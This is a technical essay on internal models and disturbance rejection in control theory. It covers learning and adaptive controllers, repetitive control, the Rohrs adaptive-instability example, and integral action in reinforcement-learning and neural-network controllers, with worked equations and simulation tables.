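In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticised Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define with a fixed formula how strongly evidence supports a prediction. As Sterkenburg (2018) recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam treated such a formula as the design for a learning machine and set two requirements. The machine should eventually learn to predict any sequence that a computer program can generate, and a computer should be able to run it.

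No computable machine can predict every computable sequence. For any such machine, we can construct a sequence that it fails to predict by setting the next symbol to 0 whenever the machine gives 1 a probability above one half, and to 1 otherwise. The machine then never gives the true next symbol a probability above one half. The sequence is computable because a program can generate it by running the machine and applying this rule at each step. A disturbance that matches the sign of the controller's output works in the same way.

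Putnam thought scientists could avoid the limitation of Carnap's formula by using the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far. Sterkenburg replies that this works only if someone eventually proposes the right hypothesis, so any specific version of the method has the same limitation. Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin developed a predictor that learns every computable sequence, but no computer can run it exactly. Sterkenburg argues that even under a looser standard of computability, Putnam's argument rules out a method that does at least as well as every other.

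In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor by the length of the shortest program that computes its predictions. For every predictor, Legg constructs a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step and whose complexity exceeds the predictor's by at most a fixed amount. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n, and Legg shows that one of roughly that complexity exists.

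The dimension argument resembles Legg's result, since handling N arbitrary harmonics takes at least 2N + 1 state variables. But Legg measures the length of the program and allows unlimited working memory, while Bin, Astolfi and Marconi measure the memory. A predictor that is very simple by Legg's measure can learn any repeating sequence, however long and irregular the repeated block is.

### Learning controllers

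None of these arguments requires the controller's parameters to be fixed. A learning controller still follows a rule that turns past measurements into the next action, and that rule includes how it updates its parameters. If the rule is deterministic, one can construct a disturbance sequence that defeats it at every step. A disturbance chosen by coin flips sets the same lower bound on expected error whether or not the controller learns. The dimension argument also applies to adaptive controllers with smooth equations, because their parameter estimates count as state variables.

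Learning does allow a weaker guarantee. Research on nonstochastic control studies linear plants under arbitrary disturbances, and *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control* (2025) explains that the learner cannot compute the optimal controller in this setting. Researchers instead measure regret, which is the learner's total cost minus that of the best policy in some class, chosen with hindsight. *The Nonstochastic Control Problem* (2019) gives an algorithm whose regret against all linear policies grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T steps, even if the learner starts without knowing the plant, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control* (Hebbar, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2026) proves a rate of √T against a different benchmark, the steady states that a linear controller with a constant offset can reach.

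The class of policies has to be limited. *Making Non-Stochastic Control (Almost) as Easy as Stochastic* (2020) cites a proof that no learner can achieve such a guarantee against the truly optimal control law when the costs are adversarial, even in simple plants without noise.

Low regret narrows the set of disturbances that can defeat a learner at every step, because any such disturbance must defeat every policy in the class almost as badly. Suppose regret is measured in total absolute error, and a deterministic learner has a regret of at most 100 after 10,000 steps. The sequence that matches its signs gives it a total error of at least 10,000, so every policy in the class must have a total error of at least 9,900 on the same sequence. If the class includes integral action, for example, a constant disturbance can no longer defeat the learner at every step.

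### Time to respond

The discrete plant is a hard case because each disturbance takes full effect before the controller can respond. A controller can do better on a continuous plant. In the earlier example x' = −x + u + d, proportional control with gain k keeps the error within 1/(1 + k) for every disturbance between −1 and 1, provided the plant starts at rest.

The smallest error bound a controller can guarantee depends on how far the disturbance can push the plant before the controller responds. Suppose x' = u + d, where x is the error and |d| ≤ 1, and the controller updates u every h seconds. If d stays at magnitude 1 with the same sign as x + hu throughout each interval, the error at the end of the interval is |x + hu| + h, which is at least h. Setting u = −x/h achieves this minimum. A controller that updates every 0.01 seconds can therefore keep the error within 0.01, but it cannot guarantee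 a smaller bound.

Without delay, the minimum error falls to zero. The controller can set u = −2 when x is positive and u = 2 when x is negative. For any disturbance between −1 and 1, x moves towards zero at a speed of at least 1, reaches it and stays there. Engineers call this sliding mode control. It also works on Bin, Astolfi and Marconi's example plant, because the abrupt switch violates their assumption of smooth equations. But holding x at exactly zero requires infinitely fast switching, which no real actuator can provide. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi leave open whether discontinuous controllers can achieve robust exact regulation in general, and warn that the approximations needed to build one may make the regulation inexact.

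### Disturbances with a known period

Real disturbances are rarely completely random, and they are rarely the worst possible ones for a particular controller. A rotating machine shakes its mounting in the same way on every turn, and a robot on an assembly line repeats the same movement all day. A designer who knows the period can do much better than the worst case.

Repetitive control uses only the period. If d repeats every N steps in the discrete plant, the controller is

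u(t) = u(t−N) − x(t−N+1)

Since x(t−N+1) is the sum of u(t−N) and d(t−N), this gives u(t) = −d(t−N). The disturbance repeats every N steps, so this input cancels it and the error is zero from the second period on, whatever the disturbance's shape. Integral action is the case N = 1, and the two-step memory in the table is the case N = 2. *Data-enabled Predictive Repetitive Control* (2024) explains the connection by grouping the disturbance into whole periods. Every group contains the same list of values, so the list is a constant. The controller in effect has one integrator for each position in the cycle.

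To reject every disturbance of a given period in continuous time, a controller has to store a whole curve, which takes infinitely many numbers. *Repetitive Control System* (1988) puts a model that generates every signal of that period into the loop and gives conditions for stability. The theorem of Bin, Astolfi and Marconi covers only finite-dimensional controllers, so it doesn't rule out exact regulation by an infinite-dimensional one. *Francis-Wonham nonlinear viewpoint in output regulation of minimum phase systems* (Astolfi, Praly and Marconi, 2019) shows that such a controller can achieve exact regulation for nonlinear plants with periodic exosystems.

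The designer still has to know the period, and the table's last two rows show the effect a wrong period can have. If the disturbance has twice the assumed period, the error is double what it would be with no correction, because the stored correction arrives with the wrong sign. For several known periods, Han and colleagues combine one memory for each, and their effects on the disturbance multiply together.

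Practical designs also give up some exactness. *Intermittent Sampling in Repetitive Control* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a low-pass filter weakens the memory at high frequencies. Errors in the designer's model of the plant would otherwise make the loop unstable at those frequencies, but with the filter the controller no longer removes the high harmonics completely. *Improving mechanical ventilation for patient care through repetitive control* (2020) notes that perfect tracking requires an exactly periodic reference signal and a memory without this filter. Chen and Tomizuka's *New Repetitive Control with Improved Steady-state Performance and Accelerated Transient* proposes a design that reduces the usual amplification between the harmonics.

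### Settling for a bounded error

Bin, Astolfi and Marconi conclude that for uncertain nonlinear plants, designers who want robustness should aim for approximate regulation, in which the error ends up within some bound. They call this "practical regulation" when the designer can make the bound as small as desired by tuning the controller.

Approximate regulation is attainable in many cases where exact regulation isn't. *Approximate Regulation for Nonlinear Systems in Presence of Periodic Disturbances* (Astolfi, Praly and Marconi, 2015) shows that, for small periodic disturbances, adding oscillators can make the average squared error as small as desired. *Robust design of nonlinear internal models without adaptation* (Isidori, Marconi and Praly, 2012) treats sums of sinusoids whose amplitudes, phases and frequencies are unknown. The error tends to zero if the controller has enough state variables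 for the number of sinusoids; otherwise, it stays within a bound that the designer can reduce by changing one parameter.

Approximate regulation therefore largely answers the dimension argument, since the harmonics that a finite model leaves out may be too weak to matter. It doesn't help when the disturbance is unpredictable. In the discrete plant with coin flips, no tuning brings the root-mean-square error below 1. To get the error down to 0.1, the designer has to change something other than the control rule, for example by installing a sensor that detects the disturbance before it reaches the plant.

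## Controllers that learn the disturbance while running

The oscillator controller for the example plant removes a sinusoid of frequency 1 but leaves an error when the frequency is 1.1. If the designer doesn't know the frequency, the controller can estimate it while running, which engineers call adaptive regulation. *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives active vibration and noise control as typical uses, because engineers can measure the plant beforehand but the vibrations' frequencies are unknown and change over time. An indirect design estimates the disturbance's model and recomputes the controller from it, while a direct design adjusts the internal model.

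### An oscillator that tunes itself

*A Canonical Internal Model for Disturbance Rejection* (He and Huang, 2026) gives a method for a broad class of nonlinear plants. A simplified version works for the plant x' = −x + u + d, where d is a sinusoid of unknown amplitude, phase and frequency ω.

The controller first computes a smoothed copy q of the disturbance, which satisfies

q'' + 2q' + q = d

The controller can't measure d, but the plant's equation gives d = x' + x − u. Using this equation directly would mean differentiating the noisy measurement of x, so the controller instead runs two filters, r' + r = x and m'' + 2m' + m = u, and sets q = r − m.

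Once the filters settle, q is also a sinusoid of frequency ω, so q'' = −ω²q. Substituting this into the equation above gives

d = (1 − ω²)q + 2q'

The controller has q and q', so the only unknown is ω². It uses an estimate p in its place and cancels the estimated disturbance:

u = −x − (1 − p)q − 2q'

Eliminating the filter variables, with s again standing for the rate of change, shows what this controller contains. For constant p,

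(s² + p)u = −(s + 1)(3s + 2 − p)x

When the error is zero, the controller reduces to u'' + pu = 0, which is an oscillator of frequency √p. The closed loop's characteristic polynomial is (s + 1)²(s + 2) for every p, so its roots are always −1, −1 and −2. A constant but wrong estimate p therefore causes an error but does not make the loop unstable.

The last step is to adjust p. With this controller, the error obeys

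x' = −2x + (p − ω²)q

If p is too high, x and q tend to have the same sign, and if it is too low, they tend to have opposite signs. The update rule is therefore

p' = −γxq

where the positive constant γ sets the speed of adaptation.

The proof that this works uses the quantity V = x² + (p − ω²)²/γ. Its rate of change is 2x(−2x + (p − ω²)q) − 2(p − ω²)xq, which simplifies to −4x². V therefore never rises, and it falls whenever the error isn't zero. A standard argument then shows that x tends to zero.

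For example, suppose the disturbance has frequency 1 and amplitude 1, p starts at 2 and γ = 1. At first x swings by about 0.22. Averaged over a cycle, the update shrinks the error in p by a factor of e about every 20 seconds, so after a minute x swings by about 0.01. A disturbance half as large takes four times as long to learn, because both x and q in the update are half as large.

### Excitation

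In this example, p must converge to ω² as long as the disturbance persists, because otherwise the term (p − ω²)q would keep disturbing x. With more parameters, the error can vanish while the estimates are still wrong.

If the designer allows for two sinusoids, the controller uses a fourth-order filter and estimates d as a weighted sum of q, q', q'' and q'''. When only one sinusoid occurs, q'' = −ω²q and q''' = −ω²q', so infinitely many sets of weights give the same sum. The controller can therefore cancel the disturbance exactly with the wrong weights, until a second sinusoid appears and those weights no longer give the right sum.

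Persistent excitation rules this out. It requires that, over every time window of some fixed length, the integral of the square of any fixed linear combination of the signals exceeds a fixed positive number, the same for all combinations whose squared coefficients add up to 1. The four signals fail this condition when there is only one sinusoid, because q'' + ω²q is always zero, but they meet it when there are two sinusoids of different frequencies.

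He and Huang prove that their estimate of the disturbance converges to the true disturbance even without persistent excitation. With persistent excitation, the errors in both the disturbance estimate and the parameter estimates decay exponentially.

### A fixed law with a larger state

The self-tuning controller has four state variables (r, m, m' and p), and its equations never change. Calling p a parameter and the others states is only a convention. Calling a neural network's weights parameters would also be only a convention if a fixed update rule kept changing them during use.

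Sepulchre and colleagues describe adaptation as adding the generator θ' = 0 to the internal model, where θ stands for the unknown parameters. In the example, p' = 0 when the error is zero, which is the integrator's equation. The controller therefore contains a model of a larger exosystem:

w₁' = w₂, w₂' = −w₃w₁, w₃' = 0

This exosystem generates sinusoids of every constant frequency, a much wider family than before, but it cannot generate one whose frequency drifts. If ω² rises steadily by 0.01 per second near frequency 1, p lags behind it by about 0.2, just as an integrator lags behind a ramp, and this leaves an error of about 0.045. Adding another integrator would let p follow this steady drift, but a drift at a changing rate would still cause an error.

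The controller also fails to cancel a sum of two sinusoids. If d = sin t + sin 2t and γ is small, p settles near 1.27, which matches neither frequency. The remaining error has an amplitude of about 0.06 at frequency 1 and 0.19 at frequency 2. The same design with its oscillator fixed at frequency 1 would leave no error at frequency 1 and an amplitude of 0.21 at frequency 2.

### Learning a wider family from data

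The self-tuning oscillator relies on d being a linear function of q and q'. Bin and colleagues describe a more general internal model, in which a linear filter with state η runs on the controller's own output u. If the exosystem has n state variables and the filter has at least 2n + 2, then in nearly all cases some continuous function of η gives exactly the input that keeps the error at zero. The theorem guarantees that this function exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, so several research groups have built controllers that estimate it from data while running.

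A nonlinear plant adds a difficulty that Bin and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg dilemma. The internal model has to generate the right input when combined with the stabiliser, which in turn has to stabilise the plant with the internal model included. For a linear plant, engineers can design one after the other because the stabiliser doesn't change which frequencies the input contains. For a nonlinear plant it may change them, so the two have to be designed together, possibly with the help of online learning.

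These methods replace a known equation with weaker assumptions. The designer still needs a bound on the number of exosystem variables and a class of functions rich enough to approximate the unknown function. The data must also cover the values of η that will occur later. Any remaining inaccuracy in the learned function generally leaves an error in the plant.

"Data-driven" may also refer to the plant alone. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers groups of machines, such as drones, that each minimise their own cost. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no machine can lower its cost by changing only its own decision. The method computes each machine's controller directly from noisy recordings, without the machine's equations, but it requires the exosystem's matrix. Its nonlinear version uses integral action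 and handles only constant disturbances.

| Design | What the designer knows | What the data supply |
|---|---|---|
| He and Huang | The plant's equations; the disturbance is a constant plus finitely many sinusoids | Frequencies, amplitudes and phases |
| Wang and colleagues, linear plants | The exosystem's equations | A controller that stabilises the unknown plant |
| Wang and colleagues, nonlinear plants | The disturbances are constant; bounds on the nonlinearity | A controller that stabilises the unknown plant |

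### Disturbance observers and high gain

If the disturbance changes slowly, the controller may not need to know its equation at all. A disturbance observer runs a copy of the plant's equation alongside the plant and attributes any discrepancy to the disturbance. For the example plant, it is

x̂' = −x̂ + u + d̂ + (2L − 1)(x − x̂)

d̂' = L²(x − x̂)

where x̂ and d̂ are estimates of x and d, and L sets the observer's speed. The estimate is a smoothed version of the true disturbance, d̂ = L²d/(s + L)², and it follows variations that are slow compared with L. The controller then applies u = −x − d̂.

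The observer still has an internal model, because d̂ stays constant when x̂ matches x. Like integral action, it removes constant disturbances exactly. A large L also makes the error from slow disturbances small.

Active disturbance rejection control is a widely used method of this kind. Its observer estimates modelling errors in the plant and outside disturbances as one quantity, so it often works well without a detailed model of either. However, it can't use what the designer knows about the disturbance. In *Internal Model Based Active Disturbance Rejection Control*, Pan and Wang (2016) add an internal model to the observer, which makes the estimate exact under some conditions.

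A fast observer also amplifies noise and makes the loop less tolerant of errors in the plant model. The table shows the error from a unit sinusoid of frequency 1, and how much a measurement error of amplitude 0.01 at frequency 100 adds to d̂. The last column is for a heater with two extra lags of 0.1 seconds each, which the designer has ignored.

| L | Error from the sinusoid | Noise in d̂ | Loop with the extra lags |
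|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | Stable |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | Stable |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.5 | Unstable |

With L = 100, a tiny measurement error makes the controller push half as hard as the disturbance. With the extra lags, the loop becomes unstable when L exceeds about 22.

High-gain feedback, u = −kx, needs no estimate of the disturbance but has similar drawbacks. It multiplies measurement noise by k, and with the same two lags the loop becomes unstable when k exceeds 24.2. The error from a unit constant disturbance therefore can't go below about 0.04.

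### The Rohrs example

In these two designs, the designer chooses L or k and can test the loop before using it. An adaptive controller can change its own gain, so it may raise the gain beyond the stability limit months after passing every test.

By 1980, control theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable for every plant in a given class. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how much these proofs depended on the class. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which is the degree of its transfer function's denominator minus that of the numerator. Real plants always have fast dynamics that the designer leaves out, which can raise the relative degree above the assumed value.

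In their example, the designer assumes a first-order plant, but the real one has an extra factor:

y = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] u

The extra factor responds within a fraction of a second and barely affects slow signals. The controller is supposed to make y follow y_M, the output of a reference model with a time constant of a third of a second. It applies u = k_y y + k_r r, where r is the reference signal, and adjusts both gains using the error e = y − y_M:

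k_y' = −ye, k_r' = −re

The gains start at k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, and the loop would be stable if they stayed there. The table shows the simulation results. The disturbance is added to the measured output, and the times are the approximate lengths of the plotted runs.

| Reference r | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability in 20 seconds |
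| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable within 70 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable within 560 seconds |
| 0 | 3 | Unstable within 1,100 seconds |

At a frequency of 16.1, the fast dynamics help delay the response by half a cycle, so the adaptation reinforces the error instead of reducing it. A second mechanism is slower but works at any frequency, and it is clearest in the last row.

With r = 0, the reference output y_M is also zero, so the error equals the measured output z = y + 3. The update becomes k_y' = −z², which is never positive. While k_y changes slowly, z stays close to 3/(1 − 2k_y), so

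k_y' = −9/(1 − 2k_y)²

The gain k_y therefore keeps getting more negative, but ever more slowly. This would not destabilize a truly first-order plant, but the real loop becomes unstable once k_y passes about −17, which takes about 800 seconds by this equation. Until then, the output appears to have settled with a modest error.

The update rule treats any persistent error as the result of wrong gains and cannot represent one from another source. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output. A persistent disturbance a tenth as large therefore still causes instability, but takes about a hundred times as long.

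### How general is the problem?

The 1983 report concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence in practice. In the journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) limited this conclusion to the algorithms as published and asked how the adaptive systems already in use differed from them. They also suggested "safety nets", such as switching to a controller known to be stable.

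Karl Johan Åström, a co-author of *Feedback Systems*, offered another diagnosis in a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues. A constant reference can determine only one parameter, but the controller adjusts two. Many pairs of gains therefore fit the data equally well, and disturbances can push the gains along a curve of such pairs until the loop becomes unstable. A strong enough low-frequency sinusoidal reference would determine both gains. If the designer can't choose the reference, the controller can monitor the excitation and, when it is poor, add a test signal or stop adapting.

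Rohrs and colleagues accepted that excitation helps but didn't consider it a complete remedy. The high-frequency reference in the first row of the table passes the usual test for sufficient excitation, but it still destabilises the loop. The excitation must be at low frequencies and strong enough to outweigh the disturbance. Even then, the loop may tolerate only a very small modelling error.

### Repairs

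Engineers also changed the update rules. σ-modification adds a leak −σk_y to the update, which pulls the gain back towards zero. A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small, and projection keeps the gain within fixed bounds. The next table shows each change applied to the last Rohrs simulation, using the slow-drift equation above.

| Repair | Setting that works | Setting that fails |
|---|---|---|
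| Leak | σ = 0.01; k_y settles near −5.8 | σ = 0.0001; k_y heads for −28 |
| Dead zone | Stop when the error is below 0.5; k_y stops at −2.5 | Stop below 0.05; k_y heads for −29.5 |
| Projection | Keep k_y above −10 | Keep k_y above −20 |

All three can keep the loop stable, but each needs a setting suited to the disturbance or the dynamics that the designer left out. None removes the error. With k_y at −10, for example, the measured output stays at about 0.14.

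The leak is the simplest repair and is still in use. *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (2026) uses it to bound the learned weights of a controller that steers thrust. In an example from *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024), a controller without a leak regulates the output very well during a persistent disturbance, but its internal estimates grow without limit. The good regulation might tempt a designer to omit the leak. According to *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024), the leak leaves an error whose size depends on the unknown parameter, so the designer can't calculate it in advance. The leak also makes the estimate an unreliable measure of the true parameter.

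With a dead zone, *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) proves convergence only to the edge of the zone. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that projection keeps all signals bounded for every bounded reference when the fast dynamics belong to a class that includes the Rohrs example. The limit that projection places on the gain must be large enough to stabilise every plant the designer expects, but small enough that the neglected dynamics do not destabilise the loop. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) uses projection for linear plants with several measured states.

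These results make adaptive control usable, but only for limited modelling errors. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability when the unmodelled dynamics are below a threshold. It also notes that a deeper or wider neural network may fit the plant better, and so leave less unmodelled, but its output may change more sharply with its input. That can lower the threshold and make the loop less robust despite the better fit.

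### Calibration and event regulation

Sepulchre and colleagues conclude from this history that adaptation reduces robustness. They see calibration as the bottleneck in regulation theory, rather than the lack of a more general internal model. The theory assumes that the outside signals correspond to some true parameter value, which the designer must supply or the controller must find. This may be reasonable for a motor's vibration, but a synapse, the junction between two neurons, may vary so much that it has no single true value.

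One proposal is to regulate discrete events, such as a neuron's voltage spikes or a pendulum's passage through the vertical, instead of whole trajectories. Many trajectories produce the same sequence of events, so the controller has more room for error.

Sepulchre and colleagues motivate this with a 1995 experiment by Mainen and Sejnowski, who stimulated the same neuron 25 times. Under a constant current, only the first few spikes occurred at the same times in every trial. When they repeated the same randomly fluctuating current in each trial, the spike times were highly consistent.

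The explanation is contraction, meaning trajectories from different starting states converge under the same input. An oscillator running by itself doesn't contract, since two identical clocks that start out of phase stay out of phase. An excitable system, such as a neuron, rests until a trigger exceeds a threshold, then produces a large pulse and returns to rest. If the triggers are far enough apart, small differences die out between pulses.

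An excitable generator needs triggers, unlike an internal model in Francis and Wonham's sense, which must keep producing its signals without input. In one simulation by Sepulchre and colleagues, the controller gets these triggers by measuring the voltage of the neuron that causes the disturbance. A controller that receives only the regulated error lacks this measurement. The simulated controller, a model of an inhibitory synapse, prevented all four unwanted spikes even when its parameters were wrong. However, the wrong parameters made the inhibition stronger than the disturbance, which is the safer direction for blocking spikes.

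A second simulation uses a circuit of four model neurons to keep a pendulum swinging. The circuit's voltages look nothing like the pendulum's motion, and feedback only advances or delays the circuit's bursts to match the pendulum's crossings. Event regulation reduces the need for calibration, but an adaptive controller still has to tune two circuit parameters that set the length and frequency of the bursts.

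Learning the disturbance while running may not remove the need for the right structure. In the example by Cecconi and colleagues, two neurons that inhibit each other generate the disturbance, and the controller contains a copy of the pair. They also considered using a single neuron, but if the plant's voltage were zero, that neuron would settle to rest and could not keep cancelling the disturbance. Sepulchre and colleagues acknowledge that there is no theory of event regulation yet, so designers have to find out by simulation how much parameter mismatch is tolerable.

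## Internal models in trained controllers

Engineers train most neural-network controllers beforehand, usually in simulation, and install them with fixed weights, unlike the controllers in the previous section, which keep learning while they run. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. It produces a policy, a function that turns the controller's inputs into an action. Francis and Wonham's linear theorem doesn't cover neural networks, which are nonlinear, but there is a short, direct argument for constant disturbances.

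### A policy that receives only the error

The plant is again x' = −x + u + d, where d is an unknown constant. The policy is u = π(x), where π can be any continuous function, including any that a standard neural network computes. The policy has no memory, so its action depends only on the current error.

Suppose that x tends to zero. Then u tends to π(0), and x' tends to π(0) + d. Unless this sum is zero, x ends up moving at a nearly constant speed, which contradicts the assumption. The error can therefore vanish only if d = −π(0). Training determines this value of d, but more data or layers can't add a second one, because π has only one value at zero.

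The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the error. If the loop settles at x, then x = π(x) + d. Let k be the steepest slope of π, so that π(x) differs from π(0) by at most k|x|. Then

|x| ≥ |d + π(0)| / (1 + k)

If π(0) = 0 and d = 1, the bound is 1/(1 + k), which equals the error under proportional control with gain k. A larger network can be steeper, but a steep policy has the usual drawbacks of high gain. A discontinuous policy, as in sliding mode control, escapes the bound, but only with infinitely fast switching.

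Memoryless policies are common in practice. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) compares classical and learned controllers for quadrotor drones. Its learned policy receives 21 numbers describing the drone's current errors in position, orientation and motion, with no history. These inputs can still contain some information about a disturbance, since a drone has to tilt to hold its position in wind. But in general, a memoryless policy takes the same action in any two situations that give it the same current inputs. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) calls this state aliasing and studies it in a two-variable plant where a hidden variable drives the one the policy observes.

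### What other inputs change

The argument depends on which inputs the policy receives, so it is worth repeating for others. The table applies when the required correction is within the policy's output range and the loop is stable.

| Inputs | Output while the error stays at zero | Can it cancel any constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Present error | One fixed number | No |
| Last N errors | One fixed number | No |
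| Present error and d | Depends on d | Yes, if the plant is as it was in training |
| Present error and its integral | Depends on the integral | Yes |
| Last N errors and last N actions | Depends on the past actions | Yes, if the network can repeat its last action exactly |

In the second row, once the error has been zero for N steps, the network's input is N zeros whatever the disturbance is, so its output is again a single fixed number; a longer window delays this but does not prevent it.

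A policy that measures d can cancel it, but its weights have to encode how strongly the plant responds. Suppose training produced u = −x − d, which cancels d exactly in the example plant. If the heater weakens to 80 per cent strength, an error of 0.11d remains, as in the second of the two rooms earlier.

A policy that takes the integral z of the error x as an input has the form u = π(x, z), with z' = x. As with any integral action, the error is zero if the loop comes to rest, whatever the weights are. Training therefore only has to produce a stable loop, and inaccurate weights slow the response without affecting its final accuracy.

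A network that receives its own past actions can build an integrator out of them. In the discrete plant x(t+1) = u(t) + d, the rule u(t) = u(t−1) − 0.5x(t) is integral action, with the last action as its memory. The coefficient of u(t−1) has to be exactly 1. A programmer writing the integrator by hand can set it to 1, but training only approximates it. If training gives 0.99, the loop settles with an error of about 0.02d.

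### Reinforcement learning with and without an integral

A recent fusion experiment closely resembles the case in the proof. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field, and when the plasma is tall and narrow, any vertical displacement grows unless a controller corrects it. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a network with four layers of 256 units to set a coil's voltage. Its only input was the plasma's present vertical displacement. They trained it on a simulation of one plasma discharge and tested it, with weights fixed, on a simulation of another. The network had to raise the plasma 50 millimetres, hold it there and return it within a quarter of a second.

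They then added the accumulated error as an external correction, and did the same for a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller computed from a simplified model of the plant. The error score in the table multiplies each error by the time at which it occurs, so it penalises lasting errors most.

| Controller | Error score | Peak error (mm) | Typical coil voltage (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
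| PID | 6.67 | 37.9 | 35.7 |
| LQR | 96.07 | 51.2 | 37.7 |
| LQR with integral | 9.20 | 37.9 | 36.8 |
| Learned policy | 14.14 | 36.8 | 24.4 |
| Learned policy with integral | 3.06 | 36.8 | 30.3 |

Adding the integral cut the learned policy's score by 78 per cent but left its peak error unchanged, as expected, because an integral correction takes time to accumulate. Without the integral, the learned policy did far better than LQR but worse than PID. This comparison uses one simulated discharge, although the policy with the integral scored between 2.0 and 3.1 on four. On the real machine, Xing and colleagues let a learned policy take over in more than ten discharges. In seven representative discharges, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as PID's, and it used less coil effort. Those runs compared the policy with PID, so they don't isolate the effect of the integral.

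The best evidence from many training runs comes from an older paper. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, trained 550 ordinary networks and 550 with an integrator to hold the voltage of a simulated power grid while the load changed. The networks with an integrator had a second set of outputs that fed it, and its value was added to the action. Under constant loads, the best ordinary network had an average penalty of 0.053, compared with 0.027 for the best network with an integrator. The penalty is the square root of the relative error, so the error itself fell by a factor of nearly four.

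A conventional proportional-integral controller scored 0.028 on the same test. In theory it has no steady error, so most of what remained was probably measurement noise, and the best network with an integrator could improve only a little further. But adding an integrator to the network doesn't guarantee low steady error. The integrator acts on the network's second output, so the loop settles when that output is zero, and only training makes this coincide with zero error. Training also became less reliable. In a second task, controlling the current in an electric motor, the median network was slightly worse with the integrator than without it, although the best one was better.

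Another approach is to change the reward. Many designers penalise the square of the error, which is tiny for small errors, so removing them barely improves the reward. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) reduces the remaining error by adding an integral term to the reward. But the reward is not used after training, so if the policy has no memory, changing the reward can only make the policy's response steeper or change which single disturbance it cancels.

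In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025) trained four reinforcement-learning algorithms on a cost that includes the accumulated error as a state variable, and compared them with a classical integral controller that minimises the same cost. In simulations of a chemical reactor and of two masses joined by a spring, all five controllers reached a steady-state error of 0.00. When a constant disturbance hit the reactor, the fastest learned policy brought it back to within 2 per cent of the target in about 3.5 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for the classical controller.

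However, the learned loops were much closer to instability. In the two-mass problem, the loop gain could rise about elevenfold before the loop with the classical controller became unstable, but only by 18 to 39 per cent with the learned ones. An integral removes the error for every plant that leaves the loop stable, and the learned policies are stable with a much smaller set of plants.

### Disturbance models around the policy

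The internal model can be outside the network. In *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026), a policy trained in simulation with ideal motors commands the motors of a real robot arm. A separate disturbance observer around the real motors cancels friction so that they behave like the ideal ones. Without this compensation, friction causes a steady offset that the policy cannot anticipate. When the arm traced a figure of eight, the observer halved the remaining error of its hand.

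*End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) used learning to tune a policy and an observer together so that a small quadrotor could hold its position in a strong wind. The observer estimated the wind's effect, assuming it was constant over each short prediction, and the policy used this estimate in an optimisation problem that it solved 45 times a second. The steady position error went to zero, while two hand-tuned controllers with their own observers converged more slowly and kept a residual error. An observer alone is therefore not enough in practice, even when its model of the disturbance is right.

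The same need arises in data-driven predictive control, which chooses each action by predicting its consequences directly from past recordings of the plant. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) shows in simulation that the standard method leaves a steady offset. One remedy uses changes in the signals rather than their values, which introduces integral action. Another adds a model of a constant disturbance at the output. The second remedy needs less computation but fails if the plant contains an integrator, as the water tank in the earlier example does.

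### Fixed weights and changing state

A controller with fixed weights can still respond differently to the same input at different times. The simplest example is an integrator, which as a neural network is a single unit that adds its input to its stored value. Its weights never change, but its output at zero error depends on the stored value, and therefore on all its past inputs.

A recurrent network generalises this. It has a hidden state h, a list of numbers that it updates at every step from its present input y. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) writes the two kinds of policy as

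memoryless: u = π(y)

recurrent: h' = φ(y, h), u = π(h)

Training fixes the functions φ and π, while h keeps changing during use. The equations have the same form as those of a general nonlinear controller, so a recurrent network can in principle contain an integrator, an oscillator or the self-tuning oscillator of the previous section. The usual interpretation is that h summarises past observations and actions into a belief about the plant's hidden state.

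A transformer has no hidden state of this kind. Its memory is its context window, the sequence of recent inputs that it processes together. If the window contains only errors, the second row of the earlier table applies, and the transformer can't hold a correction once zeros have filled the window. If the window also contains the transformer's own actions, each new action can copy the last one, so the correction can outlast any single window.

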